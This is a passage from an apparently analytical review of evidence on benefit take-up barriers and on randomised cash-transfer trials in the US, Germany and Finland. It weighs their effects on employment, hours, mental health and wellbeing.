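The walk to the desk does not explain the fall in claims, because almost nobody minded it when the claim revealed nothing about ability and cost the other players nothing. The results support both of Besley and Coate's sources of stigma, since people avoided looking less able and avoided being seen to take other people's money. Even when rank was a matter of luck, nearly a fifth of participants gave up €3 to avoid being seen taking it from two strangers. People who receive much more from a universal payment than they pay in tax might feel the same unease, though the experiment did not test this with a payment to all three players.

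The size of the effect probably does not carry over to real benefits. Few claimants have to cross a room in front of the people who are paying, and the sum was €3, while a real claimant may be short of rent. On the other hand, comparing public with private claims leaves out any shame people feel when nobody is watching, which surveys suggest matters more.

### Why the results conflict

The effect of a message seems to depend mostly on how much work is left after someone reads it. The best IRS letter more than doubled claiming among people who only had to sign a page, while similar letters did not raise claiming among households that had to file a tax return from scratch. Food stamps require an application, yet a letter still doubled enrolment in Pennsylvania. The people there were already on Medicaid, so they had dealt with a benefit office before, and the letter told them about money they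 may not have known they could get.

Lack of information is therefore a large barrier for some people and a small one for others, and it costs the least to remove. But Bhargava and Manoli estimate that using the best letters nationally would cut the share of eligible people who miss the tax credit only from 25% to 22%, because most people who miss it do not file tax returns. Paperwork is probably the larger barrier where forms are long, and help mostly did better than information in trials that compared them directly. Destigmatising wording raised clicks by 36% in Austin, but none of these trials found that it produced a statistically significant gain in applications over information alone, so stigma appears to be the smallest of the three barriers in these trials.

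That ranking may understate the importance of stigma, because the trials removed much more of the paperwork than of the shame. In the earlier example of two stable take-up rates, most people faced $64 of stigma and $60 of hassle for a $100 benefit, and a large cut in the hassle led them all to claim. A letter that cut the stigma to $50 would persuade none of them, even though stigma was the larger barrier. A few kind sentences on a postcard probably reduce stigma even less. They don't change the interview, the questions about savings or other people's opinions, and someone who is deeply ashamed may throw the postcard away unread.

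All these trials of real benefits also required people to do something before they got any money. Of those who received the best version of the IRS letter, 69% still did not claim, although the IRS had their tax returns and had picked them out because they seemed to qualify. Around 1990, according to a footnote in Bhargava and Manoli, the IRS sent the credit without asking for a form to people who had filed a return and appeared eligible. Researchers could test automatic payment by sending a cheque to a random half of such people and a letter to the rest, but none of these trials did so.

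Paying people without requiring a claim would lead to some mistakes. In the Pennsylvania trial, officials turned down 23% of applications. Missing documents may explain some of these refusals, but automatic payments based on the same records might have gone to some people who did not qualify. A universal payment avoids this problem because there is no income to check.

Any automatic payment, universal or not, would also require a record of each recipient. The French benefits agency already had records of 58% of the jobseekers in the meeting trial, and Linos and colleagues had to buy a marketing list to find people who might not be filing tax returns.

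## Randomised trials of cash payments: effects on work

An automatic payment would remove the need to claim, but recipients might work less. Researchers have tested this in randomised trials, most of which paid people monthly for a year or more.

### The OpenResearch trial

The best evidence comes from the OpenResearch trial, which Vivalt and colleagues ran in Texas and Illinois. From November 2020 to October 2023, two non-profit organisations paid recipients $1,000 a month and controls $50. Participants were between 21 and 40, with household incomes of no more than three times the federal poverty line. Household income averaged $29,900 before the trial, so the $1,000 payments added about 40%. Most participants had answered a letter offering "$50 or more" a month, so few can have joined expecting $1,000.

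The researchers interviewed participants after about 18 and 30 months and gave the later answers more weight. They also used employers' quarterly reports to state unemployment insurance agencies. Recipients were 4.1 percentage points less likely to have a job than controls, 63% of whom were working. Recipients also worked one to two fewer hours a week.

These figures come from a January 2026 revision and replace those that Vivalt and colleagues published in July 2024, which put the fall in employment at 2.0 points and the loss of other income at $1,500 a year. The 4.1-point estimate combines survey answers, which alone show a fall of 2.3 points, with employers' reports, which alone show 6.6 points. The employers' reports leave out many contractors and gig workers, and the researchers had usable ones for only 1,907 of the 3,000 participants. Most city pilots have only surveys, so they may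 miss part of any fall in work.

Recipients' income from other sources was about $1,800 a year lower than that of controls, a gap of 5.4%. They received $950 a month more than controls did, so each extra dollar reduced their other income by about 16 cents:

$950 × 12 × 0.16 ≈ $1,800

For the whole household, the loss was about 28 cents per dollar:

$950 × 12 × 0.28 ≈ $3,200

A household that received an extra $11,400 a year was therefore about $8,200 better off before tax. The household figure is less certain than the one for people's own income. Answers to a broad question about household income showed a fall of $4,300, or 38 cents per dollar received. The researchers scaled this down because a similar question about people's own income had also shown a larger fall than the more detailed data.

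Partners account for much of the difference between 16 and 28 cents. Participants and their partners together worked 2.5 fewer hours a week, and about 1.2 of those hours came from partners. Because that figure is averaged over all participants, and only a third lived with a partner, it implies that partners worked three to four hours less on average. The estimate is imprecise, but it suggests that studies measuring only recipients' own work could miss nearly half of the fall in hours.

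Participants also used a phone app to record whole days in 15-minute steps. Recipients spent most of the time they freed up by working less on leisure. The researchers could rule out even small increases in time spent on childcare, exercise, job hunting or self-improvement.

Recipients did not end up in better jobs, although supporters of cash payments often argue that the money lets people hold out for one. Their spells out of work averaged 8.6 months, compared with 7.8 for controls. They were more likely to apply for a job but sent fewer applications. The researchers built an index of job quality from 35 questions on matters such as pay, security, benefits and treatment by managers, and could rule out an improvement of more than 0.022 standard deviations. Recipients' hourly pay was 13 cents lower, a difference well within the range of chance, and a gain of more than 58 cents was very unlikely.

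Recipients became more interested in starting a business, but the number who did so did not clearly rise. They also did not gain significantly more qualifications. Participants in their twenties seem to have cut their work more than older ones, and there is weak evidence that they studied more.

The gap in work between recipients and controls grew during the trial, then narrowed towards the end, when recipients looked harder for work. After the payments stopped, it was smaller still and no longer statistically significant. Recipients knew when the payments would end, so they had good reason to keep up their skills and contacts. They would have less reason to do so if the payments were permanent.

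Lower earnings also mean less tax, but people on low pay owe little, so the government lost only about 4 cents in tax for each dollar paid out. Vivalt and colleagues point out that recipients chose to take part of the money as free time, which suggests that they value free time highly. A fall in work reduces tax revenue and total output, but it isn't necessarily a loss to the person who works less.

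### The German trial

In *Basic income and labor supply*, Bernhard, Bohmann and colleagues (2025) found no fall in employment among Germans who received €1,200 a month, tax free, for three years from June 2021. About 140,000 private donors paid for the trial, according to the *Basic Income Pilot Project* page of DIW Berlin, an economic research institute that helped run it.

More than two million people registered. Participants had to be between 21 and 40, live alone, take home between €1,100 and €2,600 a month and not be long-term unemployed. The researchers sorted eligible people into groups of 32 who were alike in 28 respects, such as income, education and political views. From 53 of these groups they drew 107 people to receive the payments, two from each group and a third from one of them. The control group had 1,580 people. The charity that made the payments also chose 15 others who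 were willing to talk to journalists, but the researchers left them out because publicity might have affected their survey answers.

Recipients' employment rate was 0.3 percentage points lower than it would have been without the money, far too small a difference to distinguish from zero. Some moved from full-time to part-time jobs. The share in full-time work fell by 5 points relative to controls, and the share in part-time work rose by 3. If the payment had no effect, a difference in full-time work at least this large would occur about 7% of the time. The table compares the main results with those from OpenResearch. The ranges in brackets show the effects reasonably compatible with each result.

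| | OpenResearch trial | German trial |
|---|---|---|
| Recipients and controls | 1,000 and 2,000 | 107 and 1,580 |
| Increase in income from the payment | About 40% | 46% to 110% |
| Employment (percentage points) | −4.1 (−7.4 to −0.8) | −0.3 (−5.2 to +4.6) |
| Weekly hours, from surveys | −1.3 (−2.5 to −0.1) | −1.3 (−3.3 to +0.6) |

The two trials have almost identical estimates for hours, but only the American one is statistically significant, mainly because the German trial paid so few people. The German estimate for employment is closer to zero, but its margin of error includes the whole American effect. If the German payment had cut employment by 4.1 points, the trial would have had only about a 37% chance of finding a significant fall. The true fall would have had to be about 7 points for the trial to have the 80% chance that researchers usually aim for.

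The large control group adds little precision because there are only 107 recipients. In a simple comparison of two averages, expanding the control group to a million people would reduce the margin of error by only about 3%. Matching similar people helps more because it removes some of the differences between individuals.

The data from Bernhard and colleagues cannot establish their claim that nobody entered unemployment because of the payment. The data do show that nothing like a mass withdrawal from work took place, even though the payment was larger relative to income than in the American trial. The 3.8-point gap between the two employment estimates could easily be due to chance.

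If the gap is real, differences between the participants may explain it. About 94% of the German participants were in paid work at the start, compared with 58% of the Americans, so the Germans were more attached to their jobs. Hours may also have been easier to adjust in Germany, where an employee who wants to work less may be able to go part-time. Many low-paid American jobs offer little choice of hours, so someone in Texas who wants to work fewer days may have to quit. In the OpenResearch trial, 44% of employed participants would have preferred to work more or fewer hours.

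In theory, a basic income could increase or reduce work. Bernhard and colleagues built a model in which workers look for jobs and bargain with employers over pay and conditions. A worker with a basic income can turn down a bad offer, so she may search for longer. She may also accept lower pay for a job she likes, in which case part of the benefit goes to her employer. In the trial, recipients changed jobs no more often than controls and sent about a third fewer job applications. There was little sign that employers gained from the payments.

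### Finland's trial without job-search rules

The American and German trials gave people extra money but did not remove conditions from an existing benefit. Finland removed such conditions in 2017 and 2018, when the government replaced the minimum unemployment benefit of 2,000 unemployed people with €560 a month. Verho, Hämäläinen and Kanninen (2021) studied this trial in *Removing Welfare Traps*. According to *Evaluation of the Finnish Basic Income Experiment*, officials drew the 2,000 at random from people aged 25 to 58 on benefits from Kela, the national social insurance agency, and everyone else on those benefits formed the control group. Participation was compulsory and the researchers used official records, so people volunteering or dropping out could not distort the comparison.

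The €560 was roughly equal to the old benefit after tax, so a person who stayed out of work was no better off. But recipients no longer had to look for work or attend programmes to get the money, and they kept all of it when they found a job. Under the old rules, someone who took a job at €2,000 a month lost on average 65.5% of the pay to taxes and reduced benefits. The basic income cut this to 42.5%, so the worker kept about €1,150 instead of €690.

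In the first year, recipients worked 1.5 days more than controls, who averaged 49 days. The true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 2.3 days fewer to 5.4 days more. In the second year they worked 6.6 days more, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. But in January 2018 the government tightened the rules for unemployment benefits, and the new rules affected more of the control group than of the recipients. Hämäläinen, one of the researchers, said in a statement by his employer, the Finnish economic research institute VATT, that the effects of the payments and the new rules cannot be separated.

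Van Parijs argues that the reform hid part of the basic income's positive effect on work. At the start of 2018 it applied to about two thirds of the control group but slightly less than half of the recipients, who came under it only if they also claimed certain other benefits. If the stricter rules pushed people into work, they would have raised employment more in the control group and narrowed the gap between the groups. That is plausible, but nobody ran a trial of the reform, so the results from the first year, before it took effect, are clearer evidence of what the basic income did.

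A result close to zero could combine two opposite effects, since dropping the job-search rules might reduce work while letting people keep more of their pay might increase it. Verho and colleagues doubt that dropping the rules reduced work much, because recipients kept using employment services at a high rate. They did so partly because they received extra money for attending programmes. Recipients with children could also claim a supplement to their unemployment benefit, which kept some of them in the old system. The trial therefore did not remove conditions entirely, but it gives little support to the fear that unemployed people stop looking for work once nobody checks on them.

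The result is also discouraging for anyone who expects unemployed people to quickly take jobs when work pays better. Long-term unemployment was common in this group, a third had only a basic education, and many may not have been able to get a job paying €2,000 a month.

Withdrawing the money as people earn more may matter a good deal in other groups. In *The employment effects of a means-tested guaranteed income policy*, Verlaat, Todeschini and Ramos report a randomised trial in which a means-tested payment to people on low incomes cut participation in work by 22%. The fall was larger where the benefit shrank faster as earnings rose. The OpenResearch fall of 4.1 points from a base of 63% is a relative fall of about 6.5%. The trials involved different people in different places, so the gap between them does not measure the effect of a means test, but it is in the direction expected from the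 substitution effect.

### Thirty American trials and two conclusions

Corinth and Mayhew list 30 randomised US pilots with published results on employment. Four of them paid at least 500 people. One was in Compton, California, where 695 people received an average of about $450 a month for two years, with 1,402 controls. Employment there fell by 5 points. Recipients also reported spending less than controls, which is surprising unless they saved some of the money or used it to repay debts. The other three were the OpenResearch trial, the Los Angeles pilot that lost 55% of its sample, where employment fell by 4 points, and a nine-month programme in Chelsea, Massachusetts, where it rose by 0.2 points.

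The average of these four results is −3.2 points, while the average of all 30 is +0.8. The Economic Security Project's September 2026 memo is more positive. It reviewed more than 40 programmes and reported that full-time work rose substantially in nearly 60% of those with relevant findings. The three results differ mostly because they count different things in different ways.

A simple average gives a pilot with 100 recipients the same weight as one with 3,202. The table shows how the result changes with the averaging method. Corinth and Mayhew calculated the first and last rows, and the other rows are calculated from the individual results they list.

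| Method | Average effect on employment (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| All 30 trials, each counted equally | +0.8 |
| All 30 trials, each recipient counted equally | −0.4 |
| The 26 trials with fewer than 500 recipients | +1.4 |
| The seven trials with at least 400 recipients | +0.9 |
| The same seven without Denver | −2.3 |
| The four trials with at least 500 recipients | −3.2 |

Corinth and Mayhew's figure for large trials therefore depends on the size cutoff they chose. A cutoff of 400 recipients would have included a Denver pilot with 402 recipients and a gain of 20 points, which would have changed the sign of the average. But that gain is far larger than any in the other big trials. The more robust finding is that three of the four largest trials, including the one with the best data, had falls of 4 or 5 points.

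Counting the trials in which employment rose or fell is cruder than averaging their effects, because a count ignores the size of each pilot and of its effect. Among the 30 trials, employment rose in 13, fell in 15 and did not change in two. Payments with no effect would produce roughly this split by chance, but so could payments with a small negative effect, if most pilots were too small to detect it.

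Half of the 30 trials had 151 recipients or fewer. In a pilot with 151 recipients and 175 controls, where about half of each group would work without the money, chance alone can put the two groups' employment rates about 11 percentage points apart in either direction. With trials this small, it is not surprising that the results range from −18.9 to +20.0 points.

Small samples make individual results less precise but do not push them upwards, so the errors should largely cancel out over many trials. The 26 smaller trials average +1.4, which should be within about 3.5 points of the true average for pilots of that kind, given how widely their results vary. The −3.2 from the large trials is just outside that range, so chance probably does not explain the whole gap. The smaller pilots may have served people who respond differently to money, or their results may be biased.

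**Attrition.** The trials with known attrition lost an average of 37% of their participants. The same loss in the pilot with 151 recipients would widen its margin of error from about 11 percentage points to about 14. Attrition could also hide a real effect. Suppose 37% of each group is missing from the final survey, and the missing recipients are 10 points less likely to work than the missing controls. If the people who answer are equally likely to work in both groups, the survey shows no change even though the payment cut employment by 3.7 points. The missing recipients could instead be more likely to work than the missing controls, and the pilots' data can't show which is true.

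Some of the Economic Security Project's figures only compare recipients before and after. In Seattle, employment among participants rose from 37% to 66% during the pilot, and in Saint Paul, Minnesota, it rose from 49% to 63% between the start and six months after the end. Some of these gains may have happened without the payments. People often enrol in a cash programme at a low point, and the Seattle and Saint Paul pilots ran during or soon after the pandemic, when employers were hiring again. In the OpenResearch trial, surveys found that employment rose from 59% to 74% even among the controls, who were receiving $50 a month.

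Estimates of the effect on work depend partly on how work is defined. For a twelve-month pilot with 110 recipients in Ithaca, New York, the Economic Security Project reports a 10-point rise in full-time work among participants, while Corinth and Mayhew list an employment effect of zero. Both can be right, because a person who moves from a part-time to a full-time job raises full-time work but not employment. Corinth and Mayhew count any paid work, including gig work, at the time of the last payment. Some pilots also count unpaid care at home as employment. In a Baltimore pilot, Corinth and Mayhew could not separate such care from paid work, so their estimate of a 7-point gain there may be too high.

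The memo also presents reductions in work as good news. It says that participants who cut their paid hours gave the time to their families, often by dropping a second or third job, and cites the OpenResearch trial's finding that single parents were 18% less likely to hold two jobs. That may well be true of single parents, but among all recipients in the trial, the fall in work came mostly from people without a main job, and time spent on childcare barely changed. The memo does not mention the trial's 4.1-point fall in employment.

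The OpenResearch result deserves more weight than either average because the study had a large sample, low attrition and data from employers' records as well as surveys. It implies an elasticity of about −0.19 for employment and −0.16 for hours, larger in magnitude than the −0.05 to −0.10 that Hoynes and Rothstein used. At −0.16, their $12,000 grant would cut the hours worked by single-adult families by about 5%, rather than the 1.6% to 3.3% they expected.

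Estimates of how tax credits affect American parents' work can depend heavily on the data used. Corinth and Mayhew describe two studies that compared parents of children born in December with parents of children born in January, who got the credit a year later. One found that mothers' employment fell by 6 percentage points within three months of the birth. The other used tax records and found no effect. A study of the larger 2021 credit, which paid up to $600 more for children under six than for older children, estimated an elasticity of −0.34, almost twice the OpenResearch figure.

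### Lottery winners

No trial has given people a large income for life, but lotteries come close, because winners are chosen at random among ticket buyers. Golosov and colleagues (2024), cited by Corinth and Mayhew, found that each extra dollar of unearned income reduced American winners' earnings by 52 cents. In Sweden, Cesarini and colleagues (2017) found a smaller response, with an elasticity of −0.17, close to the OpenResearch estimates.

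Researchers have to convert a lottery prize into a yearly income before they can make this kind of comparison. A woman who wins $1 million and spreads it over 40 years has an extra $25,000 a year, ignoring interest. If she earns $13,000 a year less, her earnings have fallen by 52 cents per dollar of extra income. If researchers instead treated the whole prize as income in the first year, the fall would be 1.3 cents per dollar. Most lottery studies have no data on what winners spend, so researchers have to assume that winners spread the money over time.

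People in the OpenResearch trial saved almost nothing. Under the usual assumptions, they should have saved about 90% of the payments for later and used only about $95 more a month than controls. Their income from other sources fell by $150 a month, which exceeds $95 even before counting any extra spending. Vivalt and colleagues conclude that people may treat a monthly payment as money to live on and a large prize as wealth. If recipients spend the payments as they arrive, the trial's results are broadly in line with the lottery studies, though the lottery figure of 52 cents is still well above the trial's 16 cents for recipients and 28 cents for households.

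If people responded as they did in the OpenResearch trial, a lasting $12,000 a year would reduce the recipient's annual earnings by about $1,900. If they responded as American lottery winners did, the reduction would be about $6,200. The lottery figure is probably too high for people on low incomes, because lottery players tend to be richer than the people a guaranteed income would serve, and Golosov and colleagues and the OpenResearch team both found that households with higher incomes cut their work more. The trial figure may be too low for a permanent payment, because recipients knew they would need a wage again after three years.

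Lottery winners also stop work while their neighbours and colleagues keep working. If the norm of living off one's own work weakens as more people stop working, as in Lindbeck and colleagues' model, a permanent payment to everyone could reduce work by more than either figure.

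## Randomised trials of cash payments: effects on mental health and wellbeing

The American and German trials of monthly payments produced almost the same estimate for working hours but different results for wellbeing. Recipients in Texas and Illinois were less stressed than controls for about a year, but felt no better than them after that. Recipients in Germany felt better than controls for all three years of payments, and still did 18 months after the payments ended.

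### Texas and Illinois: a gain that lasted a year

In the OpenResearch trial, participants answered standard questionnaires on stress, anxiety, depression and general distress. Miller and colleagues found that recipients' stress was almost 0.1 SD lower than controls' in the first year. Recipients also had less general distress, were more satisfied with their lives and had much less trouble affording food. The gains in mental health had disappeared by the second year, and by the end of the trial recipients were no better able to afford food than controls.

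Over the whole trial, the researchers can rule out an improvement in mental health of more than 0.03 SD, which would move a typical person from the 50th percentile to the 51st. This estimate is an average that gives much more weight to the later years. The first year gets a fifth of the weight in the monthly survey results, and only about 6% for questions that were also asked in the two long interviews. The researchers chose the weights before they saw the results, and the weights make sense for studying lasting effects, but we can learn little about the first year from the 0.03 SD limit.

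Miller and colleagues suggest several reasons why the gains faded. Recipients took on higher rents and debt payments, which may have become hard to keep up. Relatives may have asked for more of the money, and recipients may have worried about the payments ending. That worry cannot explain much, since the gains had disappeared at least a year before the payments ended. The spending explanation fits the financial results better. According to the University of Chicago Inclusive Economy Lab's *Policymakers' Report* (2025), recipients' financial assets rose by about $1,000, but their debts rose too, so their net worth did not change.

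The trial also helps explain why richer people report better mental health. Miller and colleagues used the control group to predict how much an extra $11,400 a year would help if income caused the whole difference. The payment produced at most 44% of the predicted gain. Some of the remaining difference probably arises because people in poor mental health often earn less. A wage may also bring status that a grant does not. The predicted gain was itself only 0.06 or 0.07 SD, since 44% of it equals the trial's upper limit of 0.03 SD.

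### Germany: a gain that outlasted the payments

In *Cash Transfers, Mental Health and Agency*, Bohmann, Fiedler and colleagues (2025) report on six surveys during the German payments and two afterwards. They measured mental health with the WHO-5 index and five questions from the Perceived Stress Scale. They also asked people how meaningful their lives felt, and how satisfied they were with life in general and with six parts of it, such as sleep and income. The table shows the effects in standard deviations.

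| Outcome | During payments: change since the start | During payments: difference in scores | 18 months after: change since the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 0.31 | 0.24 | 0.28 |
| Purpose in life | 0.25 | 0.12* | 0.31 |
| Life satisfaction, general and by area | 0.43 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Satisfaction with income | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.13* |
| Satisfaction with work | 0.14* | 0.07* | 0.22* |

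*Could easily be due to chance.

The headline results in the first column are probably a little too high. By chance, recipients started with slightly lower scores than controls on most of these measures. People with low scores tend to drift back towards their usual level, so recipients would have improved somewhat without the money, and the first column includes that improvement in the effect of the payment. The results in the second column are probably too low because they compare later scores without adjusting for the lower starting point. The true effect on mental health is likely to be between 0.24 and 0.31 SD. The effect on purpose in life is much less certain.

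Recipients also scored 0.32 SD higher than controls when asked how autonomous they felt. The researchers had not asked this question before the payments began, so they could not check whether the two groups started with similar scores.

The effect on mental health stayed roughly constant over the three years, but the gain in satisfaction with income fell from 0.68 SD after six months to 0.35 SD at the end. That gain had largely disappeared once the payments stopped, as one would expect if people get used to having more money. Satisfaction with work hardly changed for 18 months and then rose by about 0.24 SD.

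Bohmann and colleagues believe the gains lasted because recipients changed how they lived. Recipients saw friends for 1.3 more hours a week than controls did and spent €225 more a month on travel and leisure. They may also have slept longer, though the estimate ranges from 1.2 to 2.5 extra hours a week and the lower figure could be due to chance. They gave about €89 more a month to charities, family or friends. Asked an open question at the end, 67% said the money had changed their lives and 8% said it had made no difference.

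Savings could also explain why the gains lasted. Recipients saved €455 a month more than controls, or about €16,400 over three years, which is nearly 14 months of payments. With that much in the bank, they may well feel better 18 months later whether or not they sleep longer or see more of their friends. Comparing recipients who saved a lot with those who saved little would help to separate the effect of savings from that of sleep and social life.

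Bohmann and colleagues calculate that 91% of the overall effect remained after the payments ended, but this estimate is imprecise. The combined index of mental health and wellbeing was 0.36 SD higher 18 months after the last payment, with a plausible range of 0.15 to 0.57. At the bottom of that range, only about two fifths of the effect would have remained.

### Why the two trials disagree

Chance could explain the gap between the two trials in employment (see the previous section), but it cannot explain the gap in mental health. The German trial had only 107 recipients, but the plausible range for its effect on mental health is 0.16 to 0.45 SD, well above 0.03, the upper limit of the American trial's range. Even the lower German estimate of 0.24 SD has a range that starts at about 0.10. Small trials with significant results tend to overstate effects, so the true German figure may be near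 the bottom of the range, but it is unlikely to be zero.

Bohmann and colleagues most emphasise who controls the payment. The German recipients lived alone when the trial began, and each received about $1,300 a month. The American households had an average of three people, so their payment came to about $320 per person each month after subtracting the $50 that controls received. If the effect were proportional to the money per person, the American trial should have found a gain of 0.07 or 0.08 SD. That is close to the fall in stress in the first year, but above the limit for the whole trial. Sharing within households could therefore explain much of the difference between the trials' results, but not why the American gain disappeared.

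The idea that recipients had to negotiate over the money is less convincing, because only a third of the American participants lived with a partner. About a third of the German participants shared a home with someone by the last survey of the payment period, and the effect showed no sign of shrinking. Miller and colleagues compared Americans by income, age, health and insurance, but not by household size. Comparing those who lived alone with those who had families would test the German explanation directly.

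The American participants were poorer and less likely to have a job at the start, and 29% of them had no health insurance. Extra money usually helps poorer people more, so based on hardship alone, the Americans should have gained more than the Germans, but they gained less. Bohmann and colleagues argue that cash improves wellbeing only when people have enough left after paying for the basics to change their lives, and that German health insurance and benefits already cover many of those basics.

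American recipients increased their spending by about $310 a month, mainly on basics such as food, housing and transport. They spent only about $20 a month more on medical care, or 2% of what they gained. Miller and colleagues saw no sign that Americans above the poverty line benefited more than those below it, as they should have if a cushion above basic needs were decisive. The only group with better estimated mental health was people who had previously skipped medical care because of the cost, and that result could be due to chance.

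The American recipients also cut back on work more, which could explain a small part of the gap, since losing a job can harm mental health. Employment fell by only 4.1 percentage points, so even if everyone out of work as a result had lost a full standard deviation of mental health, the average would have dropped by about 0.04 SD.

The American payments began in November 2020, during the pandemic, and the gains came in that unusual first year. The pandemic may have made the extra cash more useful for a while, but it does not explain why the payments stopped helping Americans later. The second and third years overlapped with the first two and a half years of the German trial, when recipients there were clearly doing better than controls.

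More than two million Germans applied for a trial that openly offered €1,200 a month. The American letters offered far less, and only about 39,000 of the 1.1 million drew a reply. Random assignment makes the comparison within each trial fair, but people who apply for a basic income may have more ideas than other people about how to use it. The German participants were also less satisfied than similar people in a national survey with their income (6.6 against 7.2) and their leisure (6.4 against 7.1). They therefore had more to gain in the areas where money helps most directly, and the effect would probably be smaller for Germans who never applied.

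Disappointment among the controls could have inflated the German results, because they knew that others were getting €1,200 a month while they got €10 for a survey. The OpenResearch team kept the $1,000 out of its letter partly to avoid this problem. Disappointment seems to explain little of the German mental health result, since the controls' mental health barely changed while that of recipients rose by 0.32 SD. But the controls' life satisfaction fell by 0.11 SD, about a quarter of the measured effect, and their sense of purpose fell by 0.13 SD, about half of the measured effect.

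Bohmann and colleagues compared the controls with the national survey and found similar trends in satisfaction up to 2023, but they did not compare mental health scores. If most Germans were recovering from the pandemic, disappointment at not receiving the payments might have held back controls whose mental health merely stayed level. However, that disappointment would have had to last more than four years to explain the results 18 months after the payments ended.

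Recipients knew they were being paid, which could have affected their answers. A charity that supports basic income funded the German payments, and grateful recipients might have exaggerated how well they felt. Bohmann and colleagues reply that recipients' answers about work matched official records and that recipients were no more in favour of basic income at the end than controls. These checks make it unlikely that recipients deliberately exaggerated to promote basic income, but they are weaker evidence against recipients rating their lives more generously out of gratitude. The American recipients had the same reason to be grateful, but this did not show in their answers after the first year.

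A biological measure of stress would help. The German team planned to measure cortisol, a stress hormone, in hair, but too few participants provided usable samples. The American team tested blood for a marker of inflammation linked to chronic stress and found no improvement, but took most of the samples two to four months after the payments ended.

All the German recipients answered every survey during the payments because they were required to. In the last survey, 93% of recipients and 70% of controls answered. Dropout could explain the whole difference in mental health at that point only if the missing controls felt about 0.9 SD better than the controls who answered. Nothing suggests a gap that large, and people who later dropped out had scored much like everyone else before the trial.

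The amount of money per person is the best-supported explanation for the gap between the German and American results, and the selection of volunteers probably added to it. The German result is good evidence about people who live alone, have a job and want a basic income, but poor evidence about low-income families in the United States. The American trial is far larger, and most other trials there had similar results.

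### New mothers and city pilots

Baby's First Years, an American trial, recruited 1,000 mothers below the poverty line in four cities, shortly after they had given birth. The researchers gave 400 of them $333 a month and the rest $20 a month. *Cash Transfers and Their Effect on Maternal and Young Children's Health* (Duncan, Magnuson and colleagues, 2025) reports the results when the children were four. Mothers who received the larger payment had more symptoms of anxiety (by 0.12 SD) and depression (by 0.04 SD), but both differences could be due to chance. The researchers can rule out an improvement of more than 0.02 SD in anxiety and 0.08 SD in depression.

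In *Effects of unconditional cash transfers on family processes and wellbeing among mothers*, Magnuson, Duncan and colleagues (2025) surveyed the same families when the children were one, two and three, and found no early gain in mothers' wellbeing. Mothers who received the larger payment reported no less hardship than the others and, if anything, slightly more distress and worse relationships with partners. They also reported doing more stimulating activities with their children.

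The children's health was no better at age four either. The Minnesota Star Tribune's *Does extra pay help poor families?* (2025) reports that the researchers also found no difference in language, behaviour, mental skills such as self-control, or brain activity. An earlier result had suggested a change in brain activity at age one.

The payment raised the average family's income by 18%, less than half the increase in the OpenResearch trial. In a typical household of about two adults and two or three children, the extra money came to roughly $70 a month per person. A mother below the poverty line would certainly notice that amount, but it may not change how secure her family feels. Hanna, Shaefer and colleagues found a 14-point fall in positive screening tests for postpartum depression in Flint, Michigan, where mothers across the whole city receive cash, but their study was not a randomised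 trial.

A city pilot in Stockton, California, gave 131 residents $500 a month for two years from February 2019 and had a control group of 200. West and Castro (2023, *Impact of Guaranteed Income on Health, Finances, and Agency*) measured distress on a scale from 10 to 50, where a score from 20 to 24 suggests a mild disorder.

| Average distress score | Recipients | Controls |
|---|---|---|
| December 2018, before the payments | 21.3 | 20.8 |
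| February 2020, after one year | 18.4 | 21.4 |
| February 2021, at the end | 20.3 | 23.1 |
| August 2021, six months later | 22.0 | 21.0 |

The gap after one year was about a third of a standard deviation and unlikely to be due to chance. West and Castro report no significant effect in the second year, the pandemic year. But their test for that year held each person's February 2020 score constant, so it mostly measured whether recipients' advantage had grown since then. The gap in average scores was almost as large as the year before, so the benefit may have lasted as long as the payments did.

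The effect did not outlast the payments, although it did in Germany. All these results are uncertain because only about 55% of recipients and 35% of controls answered the last survey.

Other city trials give little support to the Stockton result. Miller and colleagues report that payments in Compton, California, had no significant effect on mental health or food security. The response rate was 51%, according to the University of Chicago Inclusive Economy Lab, but it was similar among recipients and controls. The payments did not improve financial security overall either, although women reported an improvement and men reported a decline.

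Recipients in Chelsea, Massachusetts, reported eating better but did not report feeling better. Hospital records showed that they made fewer visits, including fewer linked to drugs and alcohol. In Los Angeles, recipients reported worse mental health than controls, but that trial lost so many participants that the result is weak evidence.

Single payments seem to do no better. Magnuson and colleagues describe two American studies from 2020 in which families on food assistance received $1,000 once and their mental health did not change. In a third study, people who had asked a charity for help received $500 or $2,000 and felt worse several months later than people who received nothing. The researchers suggested that the money was too little to meet recipients' needs.

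Earlier reviews reported more positive effects. *Effects of guaranteed basic income interventions on poverty-related outcomes in high-income countries* (2024) covers 27 studies of ten experiments and reports higher life satisfaction and less mental distress. But 25 of the studies had a high risk of bias in at least one respect, most often because of attrition or how the researchers analysed and reported their results. The review's search ended in 2022, before the OpenResearch and German results came out.

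### Poorer countries and lottery winners

Cash payments have small but fairly reliable benefits in poorer countries. McGuire, Kaiser and Bach-Mortensen (2022) pooled 45 evaluations of cash programmes in low- and middle-income countries. Magnuson and colleagues report that the average programme in this review raised subjective wellbeing by 0.13 SD and reduced mental health problems, mainly depression, by 0.07 SD. Unconditional payments had larger effects than conditional ones, and the gains shrank after the payments ended. Crosta and colleagues (2025), cited by Miller and colleagues, pooled 72 randomised trials of unconditional payments and found an average gain in psychological wellbeing of 0.1 SD. The median payment was $29 a month.

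A payment of $29 a month had about as much effect as the OpenResearch payment had in its best year, and more than the $333 a month in Baby's First Years. The most likely reason is that $29 is a large share of a very poor family's income and buys food. Food security rose by 0.2 SD in the trials that Crosta and colleagues pooled. In the OpenResearch trial, stress also fell in the year when recipients had less trouble affording food, and both gains later disappeared. This suggests that cash improves mental health partly by removing worry about affording food, though that cannot be the only way, since few of the German participants can have been short of food.

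A trial as small as Stockton's would miss an effect of 0.1 SD, but the OpenResearch trial would have detected one after the first year. Results also vary within poorer countries. Magnuson and colleagues describe a programme in Ecuador that paid about 10% of household income. It improved the development of young children in the poorest families, but their mothers' mental health either did not change or got slightly worse.

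Studies of lottery winners can show how lasting wealth affects people in a rich country. Bohmann and colleagues report that Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini (2020) found that large prizes in Sweden did not improve winners' long-term mental health. Long-term life satisfaction rose by only 0.034 standard deviations for each $100,000 won.

The German recipients got €43,200 in total, or about $47,000. At the rate found among Swedish lottery winners, that should raise life satisfaction by about 0.016 SD. Eighteen months after the last payment, the German trial's estimate for general life satisfaction was 0.28 SD, more than fifteen times as much. Bohmann and colleagues think regular payments work better than a windfall, because people have to manage a large sum and soon get used to it, while monthly payments keep reminding them that they are secure. But the OpenResearch payments were just as regular,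 and their benefits faded within two years. Differences between the recipients may matter more, since many lottery winners already have comfortable incomes.

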